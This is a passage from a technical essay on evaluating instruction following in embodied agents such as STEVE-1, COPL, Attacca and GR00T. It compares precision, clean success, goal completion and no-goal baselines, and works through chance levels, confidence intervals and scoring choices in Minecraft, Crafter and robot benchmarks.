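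Wilcox and colleagues compared the errors of π0.5, an extensively pretrained vision-language-action model, with those of a diffusion policy trained from scratch. π0.5 mostly confused objects that look alike, for example picking up apples instead of tomatoes or peaches. The diffusion policy's errors were scattered, as if it grabbed objects at random. Yet π0.5 made more errors in total. On tasks like those in its training, it succeeded in 62.8% of episodes and had a following rate of 87.6%, which implies that it completed the wrong task in about 9% of episodes. The diffusion policy succeeded in 1.6% with a following rate of 18.9%, which implies about 7%. They explain that the better robot is more likely to finish whatever it starts, including the wrong task. The number of errors therefore has to be compared with the number of correct completions.

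### How to combine the episodes

The chance level also depends on how testers combine episodes into one score. Suppose there are four goals, each completion is equally likely to be any of them regardless of earlier completions, and an episode ends when the agent completes the specified goal. An episode then takes four completions on average, so 100 episodes contain about 400 completions, of which 100 are correct. Pooling these counts gives a precision of 25%.

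Averaging the precision of each episode gives a very different answer. An episode with n completions contains one correct one, so its precision is 1/n. The chance that the episode has exactly n completions is (3/4)^(n−1) × 1/4, since the first n − 1 must all be wrong. The average is therefore

Σ (1/n) × (1/4) × (3/4)^(n−1) = (1/3) × Σ (3/4)^n ÷ n = (1/3) × ln 4 ≈ 46%

where the sums run over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the last step uses the standard series Σ xⁿ ÷ n = −ln(1 − x). The result is so high because a quarter of the episodes end with a lucky first completion and score 100%, while a long run of mistakes lowers the score of only one episode. With K equally likely goals the formula becomes ln K ÷ (K − 1). For two goals that is 69% where pooling gives 50%, and for thirteen goals it is 21% where pooling gives 8%.

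An average of 46% on four goals could thus mean that the agent has some ability to follow instructions or none at all, depending on a scoring detail that papers often omit. This problem does not arise in Jiang and Lu's hunting test because each episode has at most one kill. Every episode with a kill scores either 100% or 0%, so both methods give the same result.

Pooling across different instructions is risky too. STEVE-1 made about 82 correct kills out of 201 (41%) in the whole hunting test, well above its 29.0% average over the four instructions. The pooled figure is higher because STEVE-1 killed most often under the "spider" instruction, and it tended to kill spiders whatever the instruction. An agent could raise its pooled precision this way without getting better at choosing between animals. It is safer to pool the counts within each instruction, then average the resulting precision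 scores with equal weight.

### Agents that do little

Episodes in which the agent completes nothing have a precision of 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Leaving them out does not change the chance level, as long as the agent is equally likely to do nothing under every instruction. Scoring them as zero lowers it, so an agent that ignores its instruction and completes nothing in half of its episodes would average 12.5% on four goals instead of 25%. In a test that ends at the first kill, scoring empty episodes as zero would make precision equal to the success rate.

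It is unclear how some of Jiang and Lu's averages treat an agent that killed nothing, since its precision would be undefined. They trained versions of COPL that received the instruction as text instead of a map. The version given the full sentence never killed a mushroom cow when told to, and the paper lists its precision for that instruction as 0.0%. The mean of its four precision scores is 31.8%, but the printed average is 42.3%, almost exactly the mean of the other three. Perhaps the agent killed nothing under that instruction and the average leaves that score out. If it killed other animals, its precision was zero and should be included. The paper does not explain the difference.

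Precision leaves out episodes in which the agent kills nothing, so inaction doesn't lower the score, and COPL's 93.1% would mean less if the agent had reached it by holding back. Its success and precision scores imply that it killed an animal in about 52% of episodes, compared with about 50% for STEVE-1. COPL's higher precision therefore came from choosing its targets better, not from killing less often.

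COPL succeeded in 48% of episodes and killed a wrong animal in only about 4%, so most of its failures were still episodes without a kill. Precision leaves those episodes out. As Wilcox and colleagues note about robots, such failures may come from misunderstanding the instruction, from problems with movement, or from both.

### Small numbers of completions

How reliable a precision score is depends on the number of completions, which can be far smaller than the number of episodes. STEVE-1's 9.4% for horses comes from 100 episodes but only about 32 kills, 3 of them correct. If one more of those kills had been correct, the score would have been 12.5%.

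The usual estimate of the standard error of a proportion p from n observations is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), or about 5 percentage points for 3 out of 32. The common rule of adding and subtracting two standard errors would give a range that starts below zero, which is impossible for a proportion. The Wilson interval, which Wilcox and colleagues use for their success rates, avoids this and gives 3% to 24% at the 95% level. So STEVE-1's precision for horses was probably below 25%, but we can conclude little more from this test.

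The average of the four scores is more certain. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the four squared standard errors, divided by four. For STEVE-1 this is about 2 points, so its average of 29.0% is two standard errors above the chance level of 25%. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. STEVE-1 may have had a slight ability to pick the right animal, but we can't tell from this test. Cai and colleagues' agent averaged 35.8%, with a standard error of about 4 points, which is further above chance. That agent probably did use the names of animals it had never trained on, and it did best on mushroom cows, which resemble the ordinary cows it had learned to hunt.

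Tests of weak robots have the same problem. On new combinations of familiar steps, the diffusion policy in *MESA* had a success rate of 0.3% and a following rate of 6.4%. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, those rates imply about 3 correct completions out of 47, so the 95% Wilson interval for the following rate runs from 2% to 17%.

These formulas account only for random variation between episodes. Training the same agent again can change its behavior, and that variation may be larger. The text version of COPL that received only the target's name had an average precision of 57.8% for dirt, with a spread of 43 points among its four trained copies. Running more episodes with the same four copies would not have made that average a much more reliable measure of the training method.

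### Rescaling precision so that chance is zero

A precision of 50% is no better than chance with two goals and well above it with ten. To compare tests with different numbers of goals, one can rescale the average precision P:

rescaled precision = (P − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

An agent at the chance level scores 0, one below chance scores negative, and one that completes only specified goals scores 1. The score can also be read as the fraction r of completions for which the agent follows the instruction, assuming it follows its habits for the rest. Those habits give an average precision of 1/K, so P = r + (1 − r) ÷ K, and solving for r gives the formula above.

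For STEVE-1 in the hunting test, the result is (0.290 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.05. Under this simple model, its instruction determined about one kill in twenty. COPL gets 0.91. On sand and dirt, where K is 2, STEVE-1's 55.3% becomes 0.11 and COPL's 82.9% becomes 0.66. Both of STEVE-1's scores are close to chance, although before rescaling its score on sand and dirt is almost twice its score on animals.

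The formula applies only to an average over all K goals, because the chance level for a single goal is the rate at which the agent habitually pursues it, q_i, and not 1/K. If STEVE-1 had ignored its instructions, its scores of 6.3%, 9.4% and 6.8% for the other animals would leave 77.5% for spiders. Habit could therefore explain most of its 93.6% for spiders, yet rescaling that score with the formula would give 0.91, as if STEVE-1 had followed nearly every instruction to kill one.

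Many realistic scenes have no simple K to put into the formula. Wilcox and colleagues print the full specification of one scene in which the robot must open a box, put an apple in it and close it. The file lists 17 other tasks that would count as wrong completions, but the chance level is not 1 in 18, because the tasks are not equally likely. One of the 17, putting a pan on itself, is impossible, and most of the others take a single movement of one object, such as putting a tomato on a tray. A robot that ignored its instruction would finish those far more often than the three-step task with the apple. The testers also don't give each of the 18 tasks as an instruction in that scene, so the robot's habits don't average out. To find the chance level for such a scene, testers have to run a robot without the instruction and count the tasks it completes.

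## Requiring success without completing other goals

Precision gives partial credit to an agent that completes its goal along with others. A stricter test passes the agent only if it completes the specified goal and none of the others that the testers count. This works well when a goal takes one kind of action on one kind of object. When a goal has prerequisites, testers also have to decide which other goals the agent may complete.

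### One wrong target fails the episode

Seo and Yoon, who built the Minecraft agent in *Attacca*, published in October 2026, score agents on two measures:

clean success = (episodes in which the agent achieves the goal and never interacts with a wrong kind of target) ÷ (all episodes)

interaction precision = (interactions with the specified kind of target) ÷ (all interactions in the episode)

Suppose an agent is told to mine coal ore and breaks a block of iron ore before breaking the coal. Its interaction precision is 50%, but the episode is not a clean success. The episode continues after the mistake, but mining the coal no longer improves the agent's clean success score.

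Longer tasks lower an agent's rate of clean success even if its expected interaction precision stays the same. Suppose each interaction has an independent 90% chance of being with the right target. Expected interaction precision is then 90% for a task of any length. The chance of clean success is also 90% if the task takes one interaction, but it falls to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, if the task takes five.

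Seo and Yoon ran three tests, called Mine, Hunt and Place. Each test has ten kinds of target, seven that appeared in training and three that did not. Each agent plays 20 episodes with each kind, or 200 per test. The target starts out of view, and the scene also contains objects of other kinds. In Mine, the agent must break a particular ore or coral block and no other kind of block. In Hunt, it must kill a particular animal and no bystander. In Place, it must put blocks on a particular target, filling every required position and placing none elsewhere.

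Here are the scores of five of the agents. JARVIS-VLA, a vision-language-action model, and this version of STEVE-1 receive a written instruction. ROCKET-2 and Attacca receive a picture from another world with the target marked. All except the released version of ROCKET-2 trained on the same 1,160 recordings of people finding and using a requested target.

| Agent | Mine: clean success / precision | Hunt: clean success / precision | Place: clean success / precision |
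|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 0.5% / 9.1% | 5.5% / 18.0% | 0.0% / 4.2% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 8.0% / 72.7% | 16.5% / 46.8% | 8.5% / 52.1% |
| ROCKET-2, as released | 0.5% / 33.3% | 10.0% / 23.2% | 0.0% / 21.6% |
| ROCKET-2, retrained | 23.5% / 73.9% | 18.5% / 55.8% | 22.5% / 56.7% |
| Attacca | 39.0% / 77.8% | 47.5% / 72.5% | 47.0% / 57.9% |

### High precision with few clean successes

On Mine, JARVIS-VLA was almost as precise as the retrained ROCKET-2 but had only a third as many clean successes, probably because it broke no block in most episodes. Seo and Yoon do not say how interaction precision treats such episodes, but judging by their numbers, they seem to have left them out. JARVIS-VLA's 8.0% is 16 clean successes, and 16 ÷ 22 gives its precision score of 72.7%. STEVE-1 and the released ROCKET-2 had one clean success each, and 1 ÷ 11 and 1 ÷ 3 give their precision scores of 9.1% and 33.3%.

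If that is right, JARVIS-VLA may have broken something in only about 22 of its 200 episodes, and it usually chose correctly when it did. If all 200 episodes counted, its 184 failures would need an average precision of about 70%. That is hard to reach with one target per scene, because breaking the target and one other block already lowers an episode's precision to 50%. It would be possible only if hits that do not break a block also count as interactions. JARVIS-VLA's low clean success therefore probably reflects trouble finding and mining the ore more than choosing the wrong one.

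On Place, Attacca had twice as many clean successes as the retrained ROCKET-2, with almost the same precision. The difference in clean success was 24.5 points, far more than the margin of about 7 points that Seo and Yoon give for 200 episodes. Unfinished work may be one cause, because an agent that puts a block in one correct position and leaves another empty has 100% precision but no clean success. This may also partly explain why the released ROCKET-2 had 21.6% precision on Place but no clean successes.

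Attacca seems to have failed differently. It had 94 clean successes on Place, each with 100% precision. If the average leaves out episodes without any placement, precision in its failed episodes averaged at most (0.579 × 200 − 94) ÷ 106, or 21%, so most of what it did in them was wrong. The same limit for the retrained ROCKET-2 is 44%, so more of its work in failed episodes could have been correct but unfinished.

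Seo and Yoon do not report the ordinary success rate on these tests. An agent that stands still and one that breaks every block it sees both have a clean success of zero, so without the ordinary rate we can't tell how many agents reached the right target after touching a wrong one and how many never reached it.

### A ban on extra achievements

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, published in April 2026, applies a similar rule to CrafText, where many goals have prerequisites. In its system, SuperIgor, a language model turns an instruction into a list of steps, and a reinforcement learning agent carries them out.

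Under CrafText's ordinary rule, a program checks the game after every step and ends the episode in success as soon as the agent has satisfied the instruction, usually regardless of what else the agent has done (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, *CrafText Benchmark*, 2025). SuperIgor's developers use a stricter rule to stop agents from succeeding with one general routine. They count an instruction as followed only if the agent completes all the instruction's goals "with no extraneous achievements triggered". The agents they compare with SuperIgor must also choose an extra action, DONE, to signal that they have finished.

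The developers never state whether a prerequisite counts as extraneous, but it almost certainly does not. The agent starts with nothing, and a furnace requires a wooden pickaxe and stone. If getting these counted as extraneous, no agent could follow the instruction to make a furnace. SuperIgor's plans also deliberately include prerequisites. An agent trained on human-written plans learned to complete 14 kinds of step in more than 70% of attempts, including collecting iron, which requires several other achievements.

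It is less clear whether the exemption covers only the steps the game requires or every step in the agent's plan. SuperIgor trains on up to 20 alternative plans per instruction, which a language model wrote by guessing what each goal requires. If a plan includes making an unnecessary sword, an agent that follows it may break the rule.

Scores under the strict protocol are far lower than those Volovikova and colleagues had reported. In the 2025 tests, two reinforcement learning agents, PPO-T and FiLM, completed 78% and 85% of instructions that asked for a single achievement. A table in the SuperIgor paper lists scores of 3% and 6% on single goals for agents of the same two types, although the text gives a range of 10–19% for agents that receive only the instruction. The higher figures may include versions in which the episode ended automatically, without DONE. SuperIgor reached 44% on single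 goals and 21% on combinations of goals.

The ban on extras cannot account for all of this drop, because the instructions and training also changed, and the agents had to learn when to use DONE. Volovikova and colleagues had also given their agents a small bonus during training, equal to the game's own reward divided by 50, for new achievements, whether or not the instruction included them. An agent trained that way would tend to fail under a ban on extras. No agent in the SuperIgor paper has a score both with and without the ban, so the ban's separate effect is unknown.

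### Five achievements on the way to iron

Suppose an agent starts a game of Crafter with nothing and is told to collect iron. *AgentKit* (2024), which describes a method for structuring the reasoning of language models, includes a list of Crafter's achievements and what each requires. According to that list, the agent must complete these achievements:

1. Collect wood.
2. Place a table.
3. Make a wooden pickaxe.
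4. Collect stone.
5. Make a stone pickaxe.
6. Collect iron.

An agent that does this and nothing else has followed its instruction perfectly. But its precision under the original definition is only 1/6, or 17%, because it completed six goals and only one was specified. For a diamond, the chain has ten achievements, so an agent that follows its instruction perfectly scores 10%. Both scores would be lower if every piece of wood counted as a separate completion.

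The problem is worse if the episode ends on success, because an agent that ignores its instruction can then score the same as an obedient one. Suppose testers ask for each of the six achievements in turn and measure what share of the agent's completed achievements were requested. An obedient agent scores 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, an average of 41%, because it must complete the prerequisites first. An agent that ignores its instruction and always works from wood to iron gets the same six scores. Leaving prerequisites out of the count raises both agents to 100%, and both would pass a test that forbids completing anything except the requested achievement and its prerequisites.

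The DONE action distinguishes these two agents. If the episode continues until the agent declares that it has finished, the obedient agent can stop after collecting wood, while the other goes on to place a table and make a pickaxe. But an agent can now fail because it never learned to use DONE, even if it went straight to the right goal.

### Making allowance for prerequisites

The most direct remedy is to leave prerequisites out of the denominator. Testers need a list of each goal's prerequisites, which they can build by tracing requirements backwards. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) describes skills in a form that makes this easy. Each skill has a success condition and a set of starting conditions, and each starting condition is linked to the skill that can satisfy it. For example, making a stone pickaxe requires wood, stone and a nearby table. The stone condition is linked to the skill of mining stone,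 which requires a wooden pickaxe.

Which prerequisites belong on the list depends on how the episode starts. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives Crafter's requirements as things the agent must have or be near, such as a "nearby table". If the scene already has a table, the agent doesn't need to place another, but a fixed list would wrongly allow it. Lists written by a language model can also contain errors. SuperIgor's developers acknowledge that their automatically built prerequisite graph may include inconsistent or circular requirements.

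Excluding prerequisites also gives an agent more ways to fail on some goals than on others. When the instruction is to collect wood, all of Crafter's other 21 achievements count as off-target. When it is to collect a diamond, only 12 do, because the other nine are prerequisites. This makes the agent's scores on the two goals hard to compare, and there is no common chance level of 1/K.

Testers can avoid the list by supplying the prerequisites at the start, as Park and colleagues did in their crafting tests. In Crafter, making an iron pickaxe or an iron sword takes one wood, one coal and one iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. An agent that starts near a table and a furnace with exactly those materials can make either item but not both, so testers can ask for each in turn to give it a fair choice between the two goals.

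A similar choice between a wooden pickaxe and a wooden sword would reveal a common habit of making the pickaxe. Both require one wood, but the human experts whose games Hafner recorded made the pickaxe in every game and the sword in only 45%. An agent that imitates people would probably succeed when told to make the pickaxe, even if it ignored the instruction.

The agent must be given the same materials for every instruction. Otherwise, the materials reveal the task, as the snow did in Cai and colleagues' test with sheep. Supplying materials also removes the hardest part of the task. Park and colleagues' agent never made an iron pickaxe without them.

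Another option is to count only interactions with wrong targets, as Seo and Yoon do. The agent needs no chain of achievements to kill a cow or break an ore it can reach, so it has little need to interact with anything else. But the testers have to design the scene carefully. In Mine, breaking any other kind of block makes the episode a failure, so an agent that had to dig through stone to reach buried ore would fail for doing what was necessary. The measure also doesn't carry over easily to tasks with several stages. For a task that runs from an oak log to diamond ore to a crafting table, Seo and Yoon report only how often the agent completes each stage. Scripts craft the sticks and put the right tool in the agent's hand.

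### Counting only what the task requires

Goal completion treats prerequisites as progress and ignores extra completions altogether. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-Bench*, use it to score systems that direct one to three simulated robots by choosing skills such as "take", "put" and "clean". For each episode they fix a set of required subgoals:

goal completion = (required subgoals completed) ÷ (all required subgoals)

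One benchmark measures the share of required subgoals an agent completes in each episode, then averages it over episodes. This average counts partial progress, which the success rate does not. On missions that need 16 to 30 skills, a small language model trained for the benchmark succeeded in 39% of episodes but completed 67% of the required subgoals on average.

Goal completion has the same form as recall, because the denominator is everything the agent should have done. A robot told to put three cups in a sink therefore scores 100% even if it also puts a phone in the water. The invented Crafter episodes below show how much the measures differ on the same behaviour. Each achievement counts once, and goal completion includes every step in the chain.

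| Told to | What the agent completes | Precision | Precision without prerequisites | Ban on extras | Goal completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect iron | The five prerequisites and iron | 1/6 | 1/1 | Pass | 6/6 |
| Collect iron | The same, plus a sapling and a drink of water | 1/8 | 1/3 | Fail | 6/6 |
| Collect iron | The five prerequisites but no iron | 0/5 | Undefined | Fail | 5/6 |
| Collect wood | Wood and everything up to iron | 1/6 | 1/6 | Fail | 1/1 |

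The agent in the last row did far more than it was asked to do, yet it has full goal completion. The agent in the third row gets 5/6 whether it was trying to get iron or makes a stone pickaxe in every episode. Goal completion is useful for measuring how far an agent gets through a long task, but it is a poor test of whether the instruction determined what the agent did.

Bernat and colleagues count an unrequested action against the agent when it conflicts with something the user said. Some of their tasks come with rules about what the robots may do, and breaking one can make an episode fail. They list these violations as a separate cause of failure.

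### When an extra completion is a fault

Few instructions are meant to forbid everything they don't mention. Someone who asks an agent to kill a pig usually doesn't mind if it picks a flower on the way. A rule against completing other goals penalizes picking the flower as much as killing a cow instead of the pig.

Some instructions explicitly forbid other goals. One CrafText example from Volovikova and colleagues is to "craft a wooden pickaxe but avoid making a stone pickaxe". An agent that makes both has disobeyed, although without that restriction the stone pickaxe might have been a harmless extra. An unrequested item can also prevent success when the instruction doesn't forbid it. If the agent has one piece of wood and uses it for a sword, it has none left for the pickaxe it was told to make.

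Other extra achievements may be necessary even though they are not listed as prerequisites. A Crafter player has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive, and the game counts all three as achievements. Hafner's experts drank water in 92% of their games and ate a cow in 89%. An agent on a long search for a diamond would probably die before finding one if it never drank, but a literal ban on extra achievements would fail it for drinking. SuperIgor's developers do not mention an exception for survival.

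Extra behavior can be evidence of a habit even when it is harmless. If an agent picks flowers under every instruction, the instructions don't control the flower picking. But the agent may still follow its instructions, going after a pig when told to hunt one and a tree when told to collect wood. A ban on completing other goals would fail this agent every time.

Clean success is easier to defend in Hunt, where the point of the instruction is to pick one animal from several, so killing any other animal is an error. In open-ended play, it would be more informative to report both the ordinary and clean success rates and to list the extra completions by kind. Readers could then see whether an agent lost clean successes by killing cows or by drinking water.

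## Comparing the agent with one that has no goal

Precision and clean success both depend on which other goals testers decide to count. Comparing the agent with one that has no goal avoids that decision, because the comparison uses only success rates. Testers run the agent with its instruction, then run the same agent or a similar one without it, and subtract:

effect of the instruction = success rate with the instruction − success rate without it

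For Cai and colleagues' agent on Plains, this gives 55% − 25% = 30 percentage points.

Subtracting the success rate of the agent with no goal from that of the agent with one is meant to remove the successes that would have happened without the goal. Habit, clues in the scene and luck contribute to both rates, so they cancel out if the two agents have the same habits and start in the same scenes with the same time limit. In practice, removing the goal usually changes something else too.

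### Three ways to take the goal away

One baseline is a separate model that never took goals, usually the one the instructed agent was built from. It acts as it was trained to, with no unfamiliar goal input to disrupt its behavior. But the instructed agent has had extra training, which may have changed its skills and habits. If that training made it faster at chopping trees, it would outperform the original model at that task even without an instruction.

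Blanking the instruction keeps the model the same. But a network trained only with instructions could respond to a blank one in almost any way. Lifshitz and colleagues and Park and colleagues hid the goal from their agents in 10% of training so that the agents could also score actions without it, as the formula with λ requires. This also trained the agents on blank instructions. Setting λ to −1 would leave only the goal-free score, so testers could get this baseline from the trained agent itself. Both teams instead used the original goal-free model as their baseline.

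Testers can also give the same model an irrelevant sentence. This looks more like a normal input than a blank does, but the sentence may itself change the agent's behavior. For example, an agent told to break a flower may walk away from trees it would have chopped without that instruction.

### Ten steps to make a sword

Park and colleagues compared their instructed Crafter agent with the goal-free agent it was built from. They chose six tasks, supplied the prerequisites and allowed only ten steps. For "make stone sword", for example, the agent started with three pieces of wood and one stone. Each agent played 100 episodes per task. The instructed agent had these success rates:

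| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Place a furnace | 100% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 98% |
| Make a stone sword | 85% |
| Place a table | 83% |
| Make a wooden sword | 82% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 79% |

The average is 87.8%. Park and colleagues call the results near-perfect, which fits the first two tasks better than the other four. They show the goal-free agent's rates only in a chart, but report that it did worse on every task, with the widest gaps for the furnace and the two stone tools, which it rarely made in time.

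The goal-free agent can do all six tasks. In full games, which lasted about 6,320 steps on average, it achieved nearly everything in Crafter. Comparing the two agents over full games would therefore have shown almost no difference, however well the other agent followed its instruction.

A simple model shows how the time limit affects the result. If an agent has the same chance p of completing the task at every step, its chance of succeeding within T steps is 1 − (1 − p)^T. For example, p might be 1% for an agent without a goal and 20% for an agent given one.

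| Time limit | Without a goal | With the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.0% | 20.0% | 19.0 points |
| 10 steps | 9.6% | 89.3% | 79.7 points |
| 100 steps | 63.4% | 100.0% | 36.6 points |
| 1,000 steps | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |

The same two agents can differ by 80 points or by none depending on the limit, so testers should set it before they see the results. They can also compare how long each agent takes, which distinguishes the two even when both eventually succeed. Park and colleagues also compared times, and the instructed agent was faster.

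A short limit also favors an agent that is quicker to craft whatever its goal. During fine-tuning, Park and colleagues gave extra weight to actions that were hard to predict without knowing the goal. This raised success at placing a table from 56% to 83% and at making a wooden pickaxe from 72% to 98%. The weighting was meant to make the agent rely more on its goal, but it could also have made the agent quicker to craft regardless of the goal. Running the fine-tuned agent with a blank goal for the same ten steps would show how much of the gap came from that general quickness.

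### The worry about cycling through every skill

Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023), in *AMAGO*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to follow instructions containing one to five goals in Crafter. They worried that it might ignore the instruction and work through all 22 of the game's achievements instead. With up to 2,000 steps per episode, it would have had time to complete many of them.

Partly for this reason, the AMAGO paper added goals for travelling to points on a grid, spaced five cells apart. This adds roughly 150 destinations on Crafter's map, too many for an agent to visit by habit in one episode. The paper's agent, also called AMAGO, completed 62% of randomly generated instructions, which would be very hard to do without using the instructions.

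The travel goals are weaker evidence about the original 22 skills. An agent could walk to the right place when its instruction names a place and still cycle through its skills when the instruction names a skill. Grigsby and colleagues also trained a version without instructions, on Crafter's usual reward, and their results allow a comparison:

| Achievement | AMAGO, told to do it | Version without instructions | Difference |
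|---|---|---|---|
| Place a table | 96.7% | 99.8% | −3.1 points |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |
| Wake up | 99.9% | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| Eat a cow | 96.6% | 81.1% | 15.5 points |
| Collect coal | 90.1% | 69.5% | 20.6 points |
| Defeat a skeleton | 76.5% | 53.5% | 23.0 points |

The average difference is only about 6 points across the 15 listed achievements other than iron, which AMAGO never collected. An agent that cycled through its skills could therefore have scored almost as well on most of them. The larger gaps for coal and skeletons may be due to the instruction, but the two versions were also trained with different rewards.

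Grigsby and colleagues say that even when AMAGO failed a long travelling task, it did not waste time on unrelated objectives. If this is generally true, it is good evidence against cycling, but they don't report how many unrelated achievements the agent completed. Because the agent had so much time, that number would be more informative than its success rates.

### A baseline that is too low

Another result from the same paper shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Grigsby and colleagues left "wake up" out of AMAGO's training instructions. The agent sometimes slept and woke up anyway, and hindsight relabelling turned those episodes into examples of the missing goal. When they later told it to wake up, it did so in 99.9% of episodes. A version trained without relabelling, which had never seen "wake up" as a goal, woke up in only 4.5%. Grigsby and colleagues attribute those successes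 to chance.

The 95-point gap is strong evidence that relabelling taught the agent this goal, which is what Grigsby and colleagues wanted to show. But it is a poor estimate of how much the instruction adds, because agents often wake up without being told to. The version without instructions woke up in 95.8% of episodes, 4 points less than the agent that was given the goal. Hafner's random agent woke up almost as often as the version without instructions, though its episodes could be longer.

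The 4.5% must therefore reflect something particular to that version of the agent. It may have learned to avoid sleeping because no instruction ever rewarded it for waking up, or the unfamiliar words may have disrupted its behavior. The paper doesn't separate these causes. A fairer baseline would be how often the fully trained AMAGO wakes up when given some other long task.

Blank instructions can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent chops a tree in 60% of episodes when told to, and would do so in 50% out of habit. If a blank instruction makes it spin on the spot, it might chop a tree in only 10% of those episodes. The instruction to chop would then seem to add 50 percentage points when it adds 10.

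Testers can check for this by looking at everything the baseline agent does. If it completes far fewer goals of every kind, the input has probably disrupted it. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate off-target goals, Cai and colleagues' agent completed about 96 goals per 100 episodes without its instruction and about 79 with it. The agent was at least as active without the instruction, so its lower success rate probably came from losing the information about which goal to pursue.

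### STEVE-1 against VPT and against other prompts

Lifshitz and colleagues compared STEVE-1 with VPT playing without a goal, in episodes of two and a half minutes. They measured amounts rather than success rates. When given the relevant written instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt as VPT, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood, and it travelled 4.3 times as far.

These ratios depend heavily on what VPT does without a goal. The two smallest are for wood and distance, and VPT habitually chops trees and runs around exploring. The ratio for dirt is huge partly because VPT collects so little of it. A ratio of 75 could mean 75 blocks against 1 or 7.5 against 0.1, so the amounts themselves are easier to interpret.

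The agent and the baseline may also differ in their earlier training. The baseline was a version of VPT fine-tuned on the early part of the game. When Lifshitz and colleagues tried several versions of VPT as starting points for STEVE-1, the best was one that VPT's developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, and it was noticeably better at chopping trees. If the main STEVE-1 agent started from that version, some of its advantage in collecting wood came from the extra training.

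They also compared relevant prompts with irrelevant ones. This keeps the model the same, so differences in training cannot explain the result. Here is how much dirt STEVE-1 collected on average with five different prompts:

| Prompt | Dirt collected |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 |
| A longer prompt asking for dirt in five ways | 26.7 |

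The instruction clearly affects how much dirt STEVE-1 collects, but the size of the effect depends on both prompts in the comparison. STEVE-1 collects 8.5 more blocks when told to "get dirt" than when told to "break a flower", and 6.5 more than when told to "collect seeds". With the longer dirt prompt, it collects 26 more blocks than with "break a flower", so a tester who tried only the short wording would have found about a third of that effect.

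An irrelevant prompt can also push the baseline below what an agent without a goal would do. Lifshitz and colleagues found that STEVE-1 pursued an item less than VPT did when its prompt was about something else, such as logs when the prompt was to break a flower. Subtracting this lower rate from the rate under a wood prompt combines the effect of sending the agent towards trees with the effect of sending it away from them. The result is useful for judging how far prompts can steer the agent, but it overstates how much more wood the agent collects when asked for wood than when given no prompt.

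### A remark about the weather

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HumanoidToolBench*, used a sentence that asked for nothing at all. They tested GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model, on a simulated humanoid robot standing at a table. Its task was to choose a suitable tool from three objects, pick it up and break two blocks of ice. They used one fixed scene and ran 100 episodes with each of three sentences:

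| Sentence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| "Pick the tool and break the ice blocks" | 77% |
| "Break the ice blocks using a tool you pick" | 70% |
| "The weather is nice today" | 84% |

The robot did 7 points worse at breaking ice with the correct instruction than with the remark about the weather. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 5.6 points, so the robot was not clearly better without the instruction. The 95% range for the instruction's effect runs from about −18 to +4 points, so the instruction probably helped little, if at all.

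The sentence may still have affected how the robot moved without determining which task it did. The robot did 14 points worse with the paraphrase than with the remark about the weather. That gap is more than two standard errors, but it is the largest of three possible comparisons. In successful episodes, the robot's arm moved in broadly similar ways for all three sentences, but it began one wrist movement earlier with the remark about the weather.

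Jang and colleagues explain that each scene in the training data determined its task, so the model could learn to break ice whenever it saw ice. Many of its successes with the correct instruction would therefore have happened anyway, as with the robot model in *LangForce*.

A model may be able to follow instructions and still show a gap near zero. There was one familiar task to do at the table, and the remark about the weather gave the robot no reason to do anything else. Jang and colleagues did not ask the robot to do a different task in the same scene, and they note that a proper test of instruction following needs an instruction that conflicts with the scene.

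### Hundreds of goals without a baseline

Matthews and colleagues publish success rates for every goal in their two benchmarks, one with 136 goals and the other with 512. They compare several learning methods but give no rates for an agent without a goal.

The success rates of an agent with no goal would matter a great deal here because many of the goals are easy to achieve by accident. Two examples are having grass on the agent's left and being on dungeon level 0, apparently the level where the game starts. One of the tested agents scored 100% on both, and an agent with no goal would probably come close. On the smaller benchmark, the same method had a success rate that rounds to 100% on 51 of the 136 goals. An agent meets some of these, such as having exactly four pieces of wood, on the way to collecting more. Others, such as having a furnace on a particular side, may take more deliberate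 action, but the success rates don't separate the two kinds.

This is a smaller problem for comparing learning methods, which was the study's purpose. A goal that every method achieves by accident raises all their averages but does little to change their ranking. However, the averages don't show what share of instructions an agent follows.

Collecting the missing rates would take little extra work. In the paper's main method, a program checks at every training step which of all the goals the agent has satisfied. The same program could count how often the agent satisfies each goal while pursuing others. Blanking the instruction would not work for the method's basic network, because that network has no goal input. It estimates the value of each action for every goal at once, and the instruction only selects which set of estimates to use.

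### A large gap without telling goals apart

Even with a fair baseline, the comparison can't show whether an agent is responding to the content of its instruction or only to having one. For example, a Crafter agent might stand still when its instruction is blank and make every tool it can when given any instruction. It would then make a wooden pickaxe every time it was told to and never when the instruction was blank. This difference of 100 points is the largest possible, but the agent would have done the same if told to make a sword.

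A time limit helps reveal an agent that makes everything, since it may run out of steps. Scarce materials help more. In Park and colleagues' test, the agent told to make a stone sword had only one stone, enough for a single tool.

Suppose the stone pickaxe task began with the same materials as the sword task, and the agent had no time to mine more stone. An agent that ignored which tool it was told to make could then make at most one of the two in each episode, so its success rates for the pickaxe and the sword could add up to no more than 100%. The actual rates were 79% for the pickaxe and 85% for the sword, which add up to 164%, so under these assumptions the agent must have distinguished between the two instructions. This conclusion doesn't depend on the goal-free agent's score, because it comes from comparing the two instructions with each other.

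## Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same

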